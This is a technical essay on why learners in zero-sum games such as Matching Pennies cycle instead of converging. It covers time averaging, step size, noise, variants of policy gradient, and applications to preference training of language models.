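Recurrence means that the players come back close to their starting point, but they need not follow the same loop each time. Whether they do depends on how many dimensions the constant quantities leave free. In Matching Pennies, the constant KL distance confines the players to a closed curve, so they repeat the same loop. Two players with three actions each, as in rock-paper-scissors, have four free coordinates between them, and fixing the distance leaves a three-dimensional surface. A path on that surface can keep circling without ever returning exactly to its starting point.

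According to Hofbauer, motion near the equilibrium of a larger zero-sum game is, to a first approximation, a combination of several oscillations, each with its own frequency. Each path winds around a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, and never closes if no whole number of laps at one frequency takes the same time as a whole number at another. The terms left out of this approximation leave most of the tori intact but generally create chaotic regions between them, where two paths that start almost together soon separate. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found this kind of chaos in rock-paper-scissors with two learners. Recurrence still holds there, but it does little to predict when the learners will return.

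More actions don't always bring this complexity. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (Yin, Chen and Sinopoli, 2026) studies a single population that plays a zero-sum game against itself. It finds that when the game has an equilibrium that uses all four strategies, two independent quantities stay constant. Four strategies give three free coordinates, so the two constants again leave only a curve. Every path inside the strategy space, apart from the equilibria themselves, is then a closed loop, and nearby starting points stay on nearby loops. The same was already known for three strategies. Closed loops therefore depend on having enough constant quantities, and the recurrence theorem provides only one.

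### Scoring actions by logarithms

The replicator equation scores an action by its expected payoff. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues replace this with a logarithmic payoff, in which the opponent's probabilities enter through their logarithms:

score of action a = sum over the opponent's actions k of A(a, k) × ln(probability of k)

Here A(a, k) is the payoff of a against k. The motivation for this score is Bayesian. An action works like a hypothesis about how the opponent will behave, and its score is the hypothesis's log-likelihood, so each learning step resembles an update on evidence.

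In Matching Pennies, heads scores row ln y − ln(1 − y), which is column's log-odds q, and tails scores −q. The difference between them is 2q. With the same calculation for column, the equations for the log-odds are

p′ = 2q, q′ = −2p

These describe uniform motion around a circle in log-odds, with p² + q² constant. Every lap takes π ≈ 3.14 units of time, however wide the orbit. From (0.8, 0.5), the circle has radius ln 4 and stays very close to the path under ordinary payoffs. An eighth of the way round, row plays heads with probability 0.727, against 0.724 for ordinary payoffs. The difference is much clearer on wide orbits. If row starts at 0.999, a lap takes 16.6 units of time with ordinary payoffs and 3.14 with logarithmic ones.

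The ordinary KL distance is no longer exactly constant under this rule, but p² + q² is, and the learners still cycle. In games where one action always earns more than another, the logarithmic score favours the worse action because logarithms of probabilities are negative. Learners therefore end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defecting in a game where cooperation is the dominant action for both players. Logarithmic payoffs are thus evidence that the cycling in Matching Pennies is robust, but they aren't a generally better way to learn a game.

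### Cycles that attract

Unlike Matching Pennies, some games have cycles that attract nearby paths. Taylor and Jonker found such a cycle in 1978, in a three-strategy game that isn't zero-sum. Once a certain payoff rises slightly above 3, the equilibrium becomes unstable and a loop around it attracts nearby paths.

The most famous case is an older one, which Lloyd Shapley described in 1964. It is a two-player game with three actions each, in which one player's gain is not always the other's loss. Its only equilibrium is unstable under fictitious play, and the players spiral away from it towards a cycle through six of the nine pairs of actions. The time they spend at each pair grows geometrically from lap to lap. Jordan later built an example with three players and two actions each, which also leads to a six-step cycle.

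Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, showed how to tell which cycles are stable. They start from best-response dynamics, a continuous version of fictitious play. Between switches of action, the players' scores move in straight lines, so one lap of the cycle multiplies the vector of scores by a fixed matrix, which is the product of a simple matrix for each switch. The cycle is stable if this matrix has a real eigenvalue above 1 that is larger in absolute value than all the others, and if scores along its eigenvector follow the proposed sequence of actions. Checking both conditions takes time polynomial in the length of the sequence and the size of the game. They also proved that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation.

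Matching Pennies narrowly fails this condition. Suppose row's score for heads leads its score for tails by c, while column's two scores are level. Under best-response dynamics, each lead changes by 2 per unit of time, so after c/2 units row's scores are level and column's score for tails leads by c. Three more quarters of the same length complete the lap and return both leads to their starting values, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. Each starting lead therefore gives its own cycle, and no cycle attracts the others. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that a lap leaves the leads unchanged in every four-step cycle, whatever the payoffs. In longer cycles the leads can grow from lap to lap, and these cycles always attract if no player has a profitable switch that takes play off the cycle.

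Shapley's game has an attracting cycle even though its flow also preserves volume. The players' scores go to infinity, so the paths are unbounded and Poincaré's theorem doesn't apply. The flow can stretch a patch of starting points in one direction while squeezing it in others. After a small push, the players drift back to the same cycle, whereas learners in Matching Pennies stay on their new loop.

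People also cycle, at least under some conditions. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins ran laboratory experiments with variants of rock-paper-scissors, in which each participant played against the current mix of strategies in a group of eight. When participants could adjust their strategies only gradually in continuous time, the group's mix went through distinct cycles, in the direction that standard learning models predict. When they chose simultaneously in separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent. The experiments also compared average behaviour with two predictions, the Nash equilibrium and the time average of the cycle in games like Shapley's. Nash equilibrium predicted average play fairly well, but the time average captured some patterns that it missed. Because participants played in groups and not all the games were zero-sum, the results support the population models more directly than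 they support the two-player orbit.

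## If average play reaches the equilibrium, does the cycling matter?

The laboratory groups cycled, but their average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium. When two NPG learners play Matching Pennies, their average strategies converge to the equilibrium probability of one half, although their current strategies never do. Whether that makes the cycling harmless depends mostly on how someone uses the strategies after training.

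### Why the average converges

Row's log-odds p change at the rate 2(2y − 1). Add up this rate from time 0 to time T, divide by T, and write ȳ for column's average probability of heads so far:

2(2ȳ − 1) = (p(T) − p(0)) / T

On a closed orbit p stays between fixed limits, so as T grows, the right side shrinks to zero and ȳ tends to one half. By the same argument with q, row's average, x̄, also tends to one half.

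If column favoured tails on average, row's log-odds p would fall without limit, but p stays bounded along the orbit. In the running example p stays between −ln 4 and ln 4, so ȳ is always within 0.69/T of one half. Row's average is within 0.35/T of one half. The duality gap of the averaged strategies is therefore at most 2.08/T. This bound is about 0.02 after 14 laps, and the gap itself is exactly zero at the end of every full lap.

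### Why regret can't detect the cycle

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate equal to the action's advantage. A player's regret towards an action is the total of that action's advantages over time, so

total regret towards a = ln(current probability of a / starting probability of a)

This cannot exceed ln(1 / starting probability), whatever the opponent does. Dividing by the elapsed time t gives the 1/t bound on average regret that Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove for every FTRL rule. The 0.69/t bound from the last section holds for a player who starts with a fair coin, as column does. Row starts with a probability of 0.2 on tails, so its bound is ln 5 / t, or about 1.61/t.

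On the running orbit, row's total regret climbs from 0 to ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 at the far side of the loop and returns to 0 at the end of the lap. If column instead anticipates row's next move, the pair spirals into the equilibrium and row's total regret settles at ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. Both totals tend to zero when divided by time, and at the end of each lap the cycling learner has the lower regret. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that an analysis based on regret "cannot distinguish between the two" kinds of behaviour.

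Dynamic regret, a stricter measure than ordinary regret, does detect the cycle. As Cai and colleagues define it, it compares a player's choice at each moment with the action that was best at that moment. Summed over both players, it equals the accumulated duality gap, as *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* points out. On the running orbit, this total keeps growing forever by 0.79 per unit of time. But no learner can keep dynamic regret low against arbitrary opponents, so it can't replace ordinary regret as a general guarantee.

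### What the average hides

The averaged strategies approach the equilibrium, but the duality gap of the current strategies oscillates between 0.6 and 0.894 throughout training.

| Measure, in the long run | On the running orbit | If the strategies converged |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the averaged strategies | 0 | 0 |
| Average regret of each player | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gap reached so far | 0.6 | 0 |
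| Average of all gaps so far | 0.79 | 0 |
| Gap of the current strategies | 0.6 to 0.894 | 0 |

An outsider who replaces the column player and knows row's current strategy can win |2x − 1| per round, which averages 0.40 over a cycle and peaks at 0.6. Against row's averaged strategy, the same outsider wins nothing. Row is safe only when x passes through one half, which happens twice per cycle, and column is most exposed at those moments.

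Training scores don't show how exploitable the current policy is. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights on rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.1, starting close to the equilibrium. After two thousand steps, the KL distance to equilibrium had risen from 0.036 to 1.202, while the players' returns stayed at zero. The finite step size causes the outward drift, but returns would also stay at zero on a closed orbit. Detecting the exploitability requires computing a best response to the current policy.

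### When the last checkpoint is what people use

Developers usually deploy the last checkpoint, the copy of the agent saved at the end of training. This is a mistake in a zero-sum game with cycling learners. Garrido-Merchán writes that the final checkpoint "is not the output of the algorithm". An agent frozen at a random moment of the running orbit will lose an average of 0.40 per round to an opponent who works out its bias, and the opponent can take as long as it needs to do so because the frozen agent never changes.

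Averaging is easy in Matching Pennies, since each player only needs a running mean of one number. It is harder in large games, because the policy is a neural network. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extend the recurrence theorem to sequential games with hidden information, such as poker, and call deep networks "inherently difficult to time-average".

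Averaging the networks' weights does not generally give the average policy, even for a two-action softmax policy. Policies that play heads with probability 0.99 and 0.5 average to 0.745, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.91. Averaging weights does work on the running orbit, because the loop is symmetric about one half. The problem is worse for networks with hidden layers. As *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) explains, reordering the hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, so two networks with very different weights can behave alike, and the average of their weights need not behave like either.

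Weight averaging can still work as an approximation when the networks' weights are close together. *Fusion-PSRO* (2024), which merges past policies by averaging their weights, explicitly assumes this closeness. It is unclear how far to trust the approximation, because the experiments in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) suggest that closeness in weights is a poor guide to similarity in play.

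Poker researchers have found two ways to obtain the average without merging weights:

- *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) keeps the network from every iteration, draws one at random before each game and plays the whole game with it. This reproduces the average strategy exactly, given the stored networks, and is affordable because they are small.
- *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) stores samples of past strategies and trains a second network to imitate their average. This needs only one network at the end, but adds the second network's fitting error.

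Cycling also causes problems for the many learners that reuse stored experience from earlier in training. Garrido-Merchán notes that this experience comes from a pair of policies that no longer exists. On the running orbit, the column player's bias half a lap ago was the exact opposite of its bias now, so a row player who learns from rounds that old moves in the wrong direction.

Averages also become outdated when the game changes. Suppose that after a long run, a match on heads starts to pay row 3 instead of 1, still at column's expense. Both players' equilibrium probability of heads drops from one half to one third. If the learners then train for as long again, the average over the whole history will be near 0.42 for each player, which has a duality gap of 0.5 in the new game. Averaging over only a recent window of play helps, but the window can't be too short. Over the first half-lap of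 the running example, column's average probability of heads is 0.30, because the average leaves out the other half of the loop, which would offset the first.

### The case of language models

People who train language models on human preferences make the strongest demands for last-iterate convergence. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats this training as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer. The two payoffs always sum to one, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant.

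Such a game can have a mixed equilibrium because a population's preferences can be circular. One of the paper's examples has three answers and three equally large groups of people. A randomly chosen person prefers the second answer to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second, each with probability two thirds. This is a mild form of rock-paper-scissors, and in equilibrium the model gives each answer a third of the time.

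Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, point out that under mirror descent, a family of learning rules that includes NPG, only the average of the policies converges while the current policy cycles, so a single trained model can't serve as the solution. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, rank last-iterate convergence as the most important property for such training, and call storing and running all past models "prohibitive". Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, raise the same objection about deployment. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says that last-iterate convergence requires careful, conservative updates.

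This complaint is partly overstated, because a developer can play the average by drawing one stored model at random for each prompt and letting it write the whole answer, as in the poker work. This takes only as much computation as running one model. Sometimes the developer can also keep just some of the checkpoints. In Matching Pennies, two checkpoints half a lap apart average exactly to the equilibrium, but in larger games the paths may not close, and there is no such simple rule for choosing checkpoints. The developer would still have to store and serve several large models, and the product would change awkwardly from one answer to the next.

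There is also some evidence that weight averaging is more promising here than in general. Munos and colleagues trained two summarisation models against a running average of their own past weights, then used a large language model to judge each final model against its averaged version. The judge preferred the averaged version 66% of the time with the slower-moving average and 48% of the time with the faster one. All these models started from the same fine-tuned model and a penalty kept them near it, so their weights were probably close together. The experiment didn't test for cycling, and Munos and colleagues warn against using it to rank the methods.

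### Who gains from convergence?

The cycling does almost no harm to the two learners themselves. Their payoffs sum to zero in every round, whether or not they play the equilibrium, so converging would bring them no joint gain.

Neither player loses in the long run. Row's expected payoff equals the rate of change of its share of the KL distance, so its total winnings up to any time equal the change in that share. In the running example, the share starts at its maximum of 0.223 and never falls below zero, so row's running total always stays between −0.223 and 0. With η = 0.1 and one round per update, row is never more than about 2.2 points behind, and it recovers the loss by the end of each lap. The average payoff therefore tends to 0, the value of the game.

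Wanting steadier income is also a weak reason to want convergence. Each round pays plus or minus 1, so its variance is 1 at the equilibrium and never below 0.96 on the orbit. The swing in expected payoff is small compared with the randomness of each round.

So the two players have no joint reason to pay a mediator to stop the cycling, and any money for it must come from someone with a stake outside the game. The clearest candidate is a developer who will deploy one of the trained policies against new opponents. In the running example, an equilibrium policy is worth up to 0.40 more per round to the developer than a checkpoint taken at a random moment, if opponents fully exploit the checkpoint. But the averaged policy gives the same protection, so the developer has no reason to pay more for convergence than averaging would cost. In Matching Pennies that cost is negligible, because averaging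 only requires a running mean. The case for paying is stronger when the policy is a large network or the game changes too often for an average to keep up.

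## What do step size, noise and other kinds of policy gradient change?

Learners follow the closed loop when they take infinitely small steps and know their advantages exactly. Real learners take finite steps and estimate their advantages from sampled play. In Matching Pennies, both differences push the players away from the equilibrium.

### Finite steps spiral outwards

In log-odds, one simultaneous NPG update is

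p_new = p + 2η tanh(q/2)

q_new = q − 2η tanh(p/2)

Close to the equilibrium, tanh(q/2) is about q/2, so the update adds ηq to p and subtracts ηp from q. The squared distance from equilibrium becomes

(p + ηq)² + (q − ηp)² = (1 + η²)(p² + q²)

Each update therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). The continuous path follows a circle, but a finite step moves along the tangent and ends outside it. A smaller learning rate slows this drift but doesn't reverse it. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per update and doubles in about 139 updates, a little over two laps. With η = 0.01, it doubles in about 13,900 updates, or 22 laps.

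Further out, the KL distance D still grows at every update, whatever the learning rate. In log-odds, D = ln cosh(p/2) + ln cosh(q/2), and the curve ln cosh lies above all its tangent lines. If D followed the tangent lines, row's change and column's change would cancel, as they do in continuous time. Because the curve lies above them, D rises unless both players are exactly at one half. For small η, the rise is about

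2η² [x(1 − x)(2y − 1)² + y(1 − y)(2x − 1)²]

In the running example with η = 0.1, this gives 0.0018 for the first update and an average of 0.0017 over the first loop, which adds up to about 0.12 per loop. D starts at only 0.223, so the loop widens quickly.

| Updates so far (approximate) | Row's highest probability of heads on the current loop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 130 | 0.9 |
| 470 | 0.99 |
| 900 | 0.999 |

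The drift slows on wide loops because the players spend most of each lap near a corner, where D hardly changes. Each such lap adds about 4η to D, but laps take more updates as D grows, so D grows roughly like the square root of the number of updates.

The averaged strategies still converge. As in continuous time, column's average depends on how far row's log-odds have moved. The log-odds now grow like √T, so the error in the average shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/T. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves a related result, that regret per round goes to zero for gradient descent with a fixed step size in two-by-two zero-sum games, even though the strategies move away from equilibrium. The averages improve while the current strategies become more exploitable, with a duality gap close to 2 for most of each lap.

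The outward drift also occurs in zero-sum games other than Matching Pennies. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that when a zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium, these updates move the players away from it and towards the boundary of the strategy space. If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players approach the same face of the strategy space as in continuous time, but then drift away from the equilibria within it. The result also holds when players use different or decreasing step sizes or different FTRL rules, and in networks of zero-sum games.

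### Is the spiral chaotic?

Finite steps also break the area preservation that held in continuous time. One simultaneous update multiplies the area of a small patch in log-odds by

1 + 16η² x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

At the equilibrium the factor is 1 + η², the square of the growth in distance. At the start of the running example, with η = 0.1, it is 1.0064.

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that this expansion occurs in every two-player zero-sum game except trivial ones, in which each player's best action doesn't depend on the opponent. As long as every action keeps a probability of at least δ, the volume of a set of starting points, measured in accumulated payoffs, grows exponentially. Some nearby starting points must therefore separate exponentially fast, which is why Cheung and Piliouras call the learning chaotic. For fixed δ, a tiny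 difference between such points doubles in at most order 1/η² updates, where η is the learning rate. The theorem requires η to be small. When each player has two actions, η can be at most 1/512, and possibly less depending on δ and the payoffs.

"Chaos" is a strong word for what happens in Matching Pennies. The area factor falls towards 1 as the loop widens. Multiplying the factors along the whole path from (0.8, 0.5) gives a little over three, so a small patch never grows to more than about three and a half times its original area, however long the players train. The area grows exponentially only while play stays well inside the square, and the outward drift soon ends that growth. Nearby learners still drift out of phase because wider loops take longer, but this also happens in continuous time.

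### Shrinking the steps

Suppose the learning rate changes over time and equals η_t at update t. Each update adds at most η_t² to D, so D stays bounded if the sum of η_t² is finite. If the sum is infinite, D grows without limit.

The usual no-regret schedule, with η_t proportional to 1/√t, has an infinite sum of squares. If η_t = 1/√t and players are close to equilibrium, their distance from it grows by a factor of √(t + 1) after t updates. With η_t = 0.1/√t, the distance grows only like t^0.005, which is too slow to notice in a training run. For larger games, Cheung and Piliouras proved that with steps of order 1/√t and a large enough constant, every small region of starting points contains some from which play eventually comes close to the boundary.

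Shrinking the steps can stop the outward drift, but it doesn't bring the players to the equilibrium. If η_t = 1/t, the players' distance from a nearby equilibrium never grows by more than a factor of 1.92, and they settle onto a closed loop, which they travel ever more slowly. The elapsed learning time after t updates is only about ln t, so each lap takes about 535 times as many updates as the one before. A developer watching the strategies might think they had converged when they had only slowed down somewhere on the loop.

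### Taking turns

The drift disappears almost completely if the players take turns. Suppose that row updates first and column then responds to row's new strategy:

p_new = p + 2η tanh(q/2)

q_new = q − 2η tanh(p_new/2)

Each half of this update moves one player by an amount that depends only on the other player's position, so it shears regions of the plane without changing their area. The whole update therefore preserves area exactly. Near equilibrium, the quantity p² + q² + ηpq also stays constant. For η below 2, the curves on which it is constant are ellipses, so the players circle the equilibrium without drifting outwards.

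In the running example with η = 0.1, D + ηu/2 stays nearly constant. Since row's payoff u stays between about −0.2 and 0.2, D stays within about 0.01 of 0.223. After 470 updates, these learners are still close to their original loop, while simultaneous learners have reached a loop on which row plays heads with probability 0.99.

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the corresponding result for players who take turns updating by plain gradient descent, with strategies that can be any real vectors. The players' energy plus a term proportional to the current payoff stays constant, and the update preserves volume. If the step sizes η₁ and η₂ satisfy √(η₁η₂) < 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is a measure of the payoff matrix's size, the paths stay bounded and almost all of them return arbitrarily close to their start.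 A player who takes turns in this way also has bounded total regret against any opponent, even with a fixed step size.

The proof doesn't cover NPG, whose probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. But alternating updates are a standard method for simulating Hamiltonian systems such as planetary orbits, where they keep the energy nearly constant for times that grow exponentially in 1/η. NPG in Matching Pennies is also Hamiltonian, so alternating updates probably behave the same way there when η is small.

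Developers often train two competing neural networks by updating them in turn, which saves memory because nobody has to store the previous version of either network. But taking turns needs some coordination, which independent competitors may not have, and the learners still cycle.

### What sampled rewards add

So far, each learner has known exactly what its actions would earn on average. In practice, it estimates this from the rounds it plays. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list random exploration, random changes in the environment and noisy gradient updates among the sources of randomness that replicator models average out. They argue that averaging these out can make the models' predictions differ from what real agents do.

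Noise drives the learners away from equilibrium on average, even when it favours no direction, because a random push from a point on a circle is slightly more likely to end outside the circle than inside it. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows this in the simplest zero-sum game with a rotating gradient. Without noise, the players circle at a constant distance from equilibrium. With noise of strength σ, the average squared distance grows in proportion to σ²t, and the expected time for the players to get closer to equilibrium than they started is infinite.

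For comparison, they add the same noise to a zero-sum game in which each player's payoff falls as that player moves away from equilibrium. The average squared distance from equilibrium then levels off at σ². Noisy learners therefore keep fluctuating around the equilibrium even with a steady inward pull, which Matching Pennies lacks.

The size of the effect in Matching Pennies depends on what each learner observes. In one common setup, a player sees its opponent's action and works out what each of its own actions would have earned. If column plays heads, row's log-odds rise by 2η, and if column plays tails, they fall by 2η. The average change is the same as with exact advantages, but individual changes are larger. For small η, D now rises on average by

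2η² [x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)]

Some learners see only the reward for the action they played. They can divide that reward by the action's probability, which makes their estimate correct on average. Rare actions then cause large jumps, and D rises by about η² per update on average, whatever the players' current strategies, as long as they play every action with probability well above η.

| What each learner observes (η = 0.1) | Average rise in D per update at equilibrium | At (0.8, 0.5) | Over the first loop |
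|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantages | 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 |
| The opponent's sampled action | 0.01 | 0.0082 | 0.0081 |
| Only its own reward | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With one sampled round per update, noise therefore contributes more to the drift than step size does. Players who start exactly at the equilibrium would never move with exact advantages, but with this noise they reach the average distance of the running example after roughly 25 updates. In the second setup, averaging over 100 rounds per update cuts the average rise from 0.0081 to about 0.0018, and almost all of the remaining rise comes from the finite step size. Any payment meant to hold learners at the equilibrium when they use sampled rounds must first offset this drift.

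*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies players who see their opponent's sampled action and update with a fixed learning rate. If the game has an interior equilibrium with rational probabilities, the share of time that play spends in any closed region in the interior of the strategy space goes to zero. Once play has left such a region, the expected time to return is infinite. In two-player games, players eventually play almost pure strategies almost all the time.

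Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, 2025) added continuous noise to the payoffs of FTRL learners. They found that in any game, each player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the average distance from equilibrium goes to infinity. The players can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium. Matching Pennies has none, so its players keep moving from one nearly pure strategy to another.

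This last result depends on how noise enters the model. Cauvin and colleagues point out that play in zero-sum games typically converges to the boundary in two older versions of the noisy replicator equation, one from biology and one based on imitation. In their own model, play drifts toward the boundary on average, but individual paths needn't converge to it. The noise in their model affects the payoffs that a learner adds up, which makes it a closer match for NPG.

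Noise can also look harmless if we track only the average strategy over many training runs, because that average can move towards the equilibrium while the individual runs spread out away from it. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives a noisy equation for plain softmax policy gradient with two actions. The equation contains a term proportional to x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), where x is the probability of one action. This term pulls the average probability towards one half, because a random push in log-odds towards one half changes the probability more than an equal push away from it. The paper studies social dilemmas, but the term comes from the softmax function, so it also applies in Matching Pennies, where the equilibrium probability is one half.

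### Other kinds of policy gradient

A projected-gradient learner's parameters are the probabilities themselves. It moves them in the direction that increases its payoff and, if the result isn't a valid strategy, replaces it with the nearest valid one. Inside the square, two such learners follow the same circle as the FTRL players with squared penalties.

A plain softmax learner keeps the probability factor that the natural gradient removes, so each θ changes at a rate equal to its action's probability times its advantage. Subtracting the rate for tails from the rate for heads gives

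p′ = 4x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

A probability changes at x(1 − x) times the rate of its log-odds, so

x′ = 4x²(1 − x)²(2y − 1)

y′ = −4y²(1 − y)²(2x − 1)

Russell and colleagues obtain the same factor, x²(1 − x)², for any two-action game. To find the orbit, we need a function of x whose rate of change cancels this factor. The function 1/(x(1 − x)) does so:

d/dt [1/(x(1 − x))] = (2x − 1)x′ / (x²(1 − x)²) = 4(2x − 1)(2y − 1) = 4u

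The same calculation for the column player gives −4u, so the sum 1/(x(1 − x)) + 1/(y(1 − y)) is constant and the players again follow a closed loop.

The table compares the three rules. The first four rows describe the small-step limit, and the last uses simultaneous updates with η = 0.1.

| | Projected gradient | Natural gradient (NPG) | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of x | 2y − 1 | 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1) | 4x²(1 − x)²(2y − 1) |
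| What stays constant | (x − ½)² + (y − ½)² | x(1 − x)y(1 − y) | 1/(x(1 − x)) + 1/(y(1 − y)) |
| Time for a lap from (0.8, 0.5) | 3.1 | 7.0 | 15.9 |
| Time for a lap from (0.99, 0.5) | 3.1 | 12.1 | more than 97 |
| Updates for a small distance to double | 35 | 139 | 555 |

Starting from (0.8, 0.5), all three loops run between 0.2 and 0.8 for both players, and their shapes are hard to tell apart by eye. Where the players favour heads equally, each plays heads with probability 0.712 under projected gradient, 0.724 under NPG and 0.734 under softmax. The doubling times mostly reflect how fast each rule moves for a given η, so they don't show that softmax is inherently more stable.

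Under projected gradient, the players' circle stays inside the square only if its radius is at most one half. If they start further out, they hit a side and slide along it until the opponent's bias reverses. They leave the side at its midpoint and then follow the circle of radius one half. Different starting points near the corners therefore end up on the same loop, which never happens under NPG. With η = 0.1, simultaneous updates from (0.8, 0.5) reach the sides after about 26 steps. The sides stop further drift, but the players keep cycling, and each regularly comes close to playing a single action with certainty.

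*The evolutionary dynamics of soft-max policy gradient in multi-agent settings* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2025) extends the softmax result beyond two actions. It proves that the continuous dynamics preserve the volume of a set of starting points when each player learns separately. The players therefore can't converge if the game's only equilibrium is interior. The paper's experiments also suggest that volume grows over time, which it interprets as a sign of chaos.

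### Why plain softmax adapts slowly

The long softmax lap from (0.99, 0.5) follows from the conserved quantity. In the first quarter of the lap, row's term 1/(x(1 − x)) must fall from 101 to 4. It changes at the rate 4u, and |u| is at most 1, so this takes more than 24 units of time. As the rarest action's probability shrinks, the lap time grows in proportion to one over that probability under softmax, but only logarithmically under NPG.

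The difference is clearer against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. Suppose row plays heads with probability 0.99 and column starts to play tails every time. NPG lowers row's log-odds of heads at a constant rate of 2, so the probability reaches one half after 2.3 units of time, or 23 updates at η = 0.1. The softmax learner takes 27 units, or about 270 updates. Near one half it moves half as fast as NPG, so most of the delay comes from starting near certainty.

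Hennes and colleagues tested this by comparing softmax policy gradient with Hedge against the opponent described earlier, who switches from heads to tails partway through. Hedge is another name for the multiplicative-weights rule that NPG follows here. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly like √T, even when its step size was tuned separately for each game length T, while Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant.

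They then gave the learner a third action that always loses the round. A good learner should ignore it, and Hedge's regret stayed constant. But the softmax learner's regret grew in proportion to T, so its regret per round no longer went to zero. When the opponent switches to tails, the learner is playing heads almost all the time. It raises the parameter for tails slowly because it rarely plays tails. It also lowers the parameter for heads slowly, because heads now earns −1, which is close to the learner's average payoff. The learner hardly lowers the parameter for the losing action either, because that action has a low probability and also earns close to the average.

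Their remedy, Neural Replicator Dynamics, skips the softmax when computing the gradient, and with a single state it reduces to Hedge. Skipping the softmax makes a learner much better at following a changing opponent. But in self-play on Matching Pennies, the method follows exactly the same orbit as NPG, so faster adaptation doesn't lead to convergence.

Hennes and colleagues also found that the time average of softmax gradient fails to reach the equilibrium in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, where the replicator equation's average does reach it. This can't happen in games with two actions per player, such as Matching Pennies, even though softmax gradient also slows down near certainty there. Dividing x′ by 2x²(1 − x)² leaves the payoff difference between row's two actions. On a closed loop, the integral of this difference over time stays bounded, so its average goes to zero and column's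 average probability converges to its equilibrium value.

### Beyond matrix games

In ordinary Matching Pennies, the players face the same payoff table in every round. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (2026) studies a stochastic-game version, in which the players' actions also influence which state they face next. Its agents are actor-critic learners, which improve a policy using a learned estimate of future reward. Their learning is chaotic even in equations that average out the sampling noise, whereas learning in the one-state game follows regular loops. A bonus for random play reduces the chaos and brings the agents to equilibrium, but it also changes what they are trying to maximise.

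Policy gradient can also fail in games with continuous actions. In a linear-quadratic game, several players steer a shared system whose next state is a linear function of the current state and their actions. Each player tries to minimize a quadratic function of the state and the actions, using a policy matrix that turns the state into an action. In 2020, Mazumdar, Ratliff, Jordan and Sastry gave conditions under which policy-gradient learners in these games avoid the Nash equilibrium even when they start close to it, and generated many games that meet the conditions. In simulations of those games, the learners settled into limit cycles whose time average was not a Nash equilibrium.

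Those linear-quadratic games are general-sum, meaning that one player's gain needn't be another's loss, and this changes the cause of the cycling. Near an equilibrium, a player's effect on its own payoff can't push it away, or the point wouldn't be an equilibrium, so any outward push under gradient learning must come from the players' effects on each other. In a zero-sum game these effects are equal and opposite, so they turn the players around the equilibrium without pushing them outwards. In a general-sum game they needn't cancel, and the equilibrium can repel even learners that take infinitely small steps with exact gradients. Smaller steps and better gradient estimates would remove the outward drift in Matching Pennies, but they wouldn't help in those games.

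## Can fixed or scheduled payments stop the cycling?

In Matching Pennies, smaller steps and better estimates still leave the learners cycling in a closed loop. A mediator could try to stop the cycling with payments. The simplest is a fixed payment, such as a bonus for the row player whenever it plays heads. When the learners take small steps, no fixed payment makes an interior equilibrium attract them. Scheduled payments can bring the learners to the equilibrium from one known starting point, but not from a whole range of starting points.

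### What a fixed payment can change

A fixed payment scheme sets an amount for each player in each of the four cells of the payoff table. An NPG learner responds only to how much more heads earns than tails. For row this difference is a straight line in y, and for column it is a straight line in x:

f(y) = a + by for row, g(x) = c + dx for column

In ordinary Matching Pennies, row's payoff difference between its two actions is f(y) = 4y − 2, and column's is g(x) = 2 − 4x. Payments can shift either line or change its slope, but they can't make row's difference depend on its own strategy x, or column's on its own strategy y.

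Some payments have no effect on learning. If row gets a bonus whenever column plays tails, both of row's actions gain the same amount, so the difference between their payoffs stays the same. A mediator therefore never needs fines, since a bonus of 0.4 on heads changes row's strategy exactly as a fine of 0.4 on tails would.

### Why the equilibrium never attracts

With these differences, the replicator equations for any two-by-two game are

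x′ = x(1 − x) f(y)

y′ = y(1 − y) g(x)
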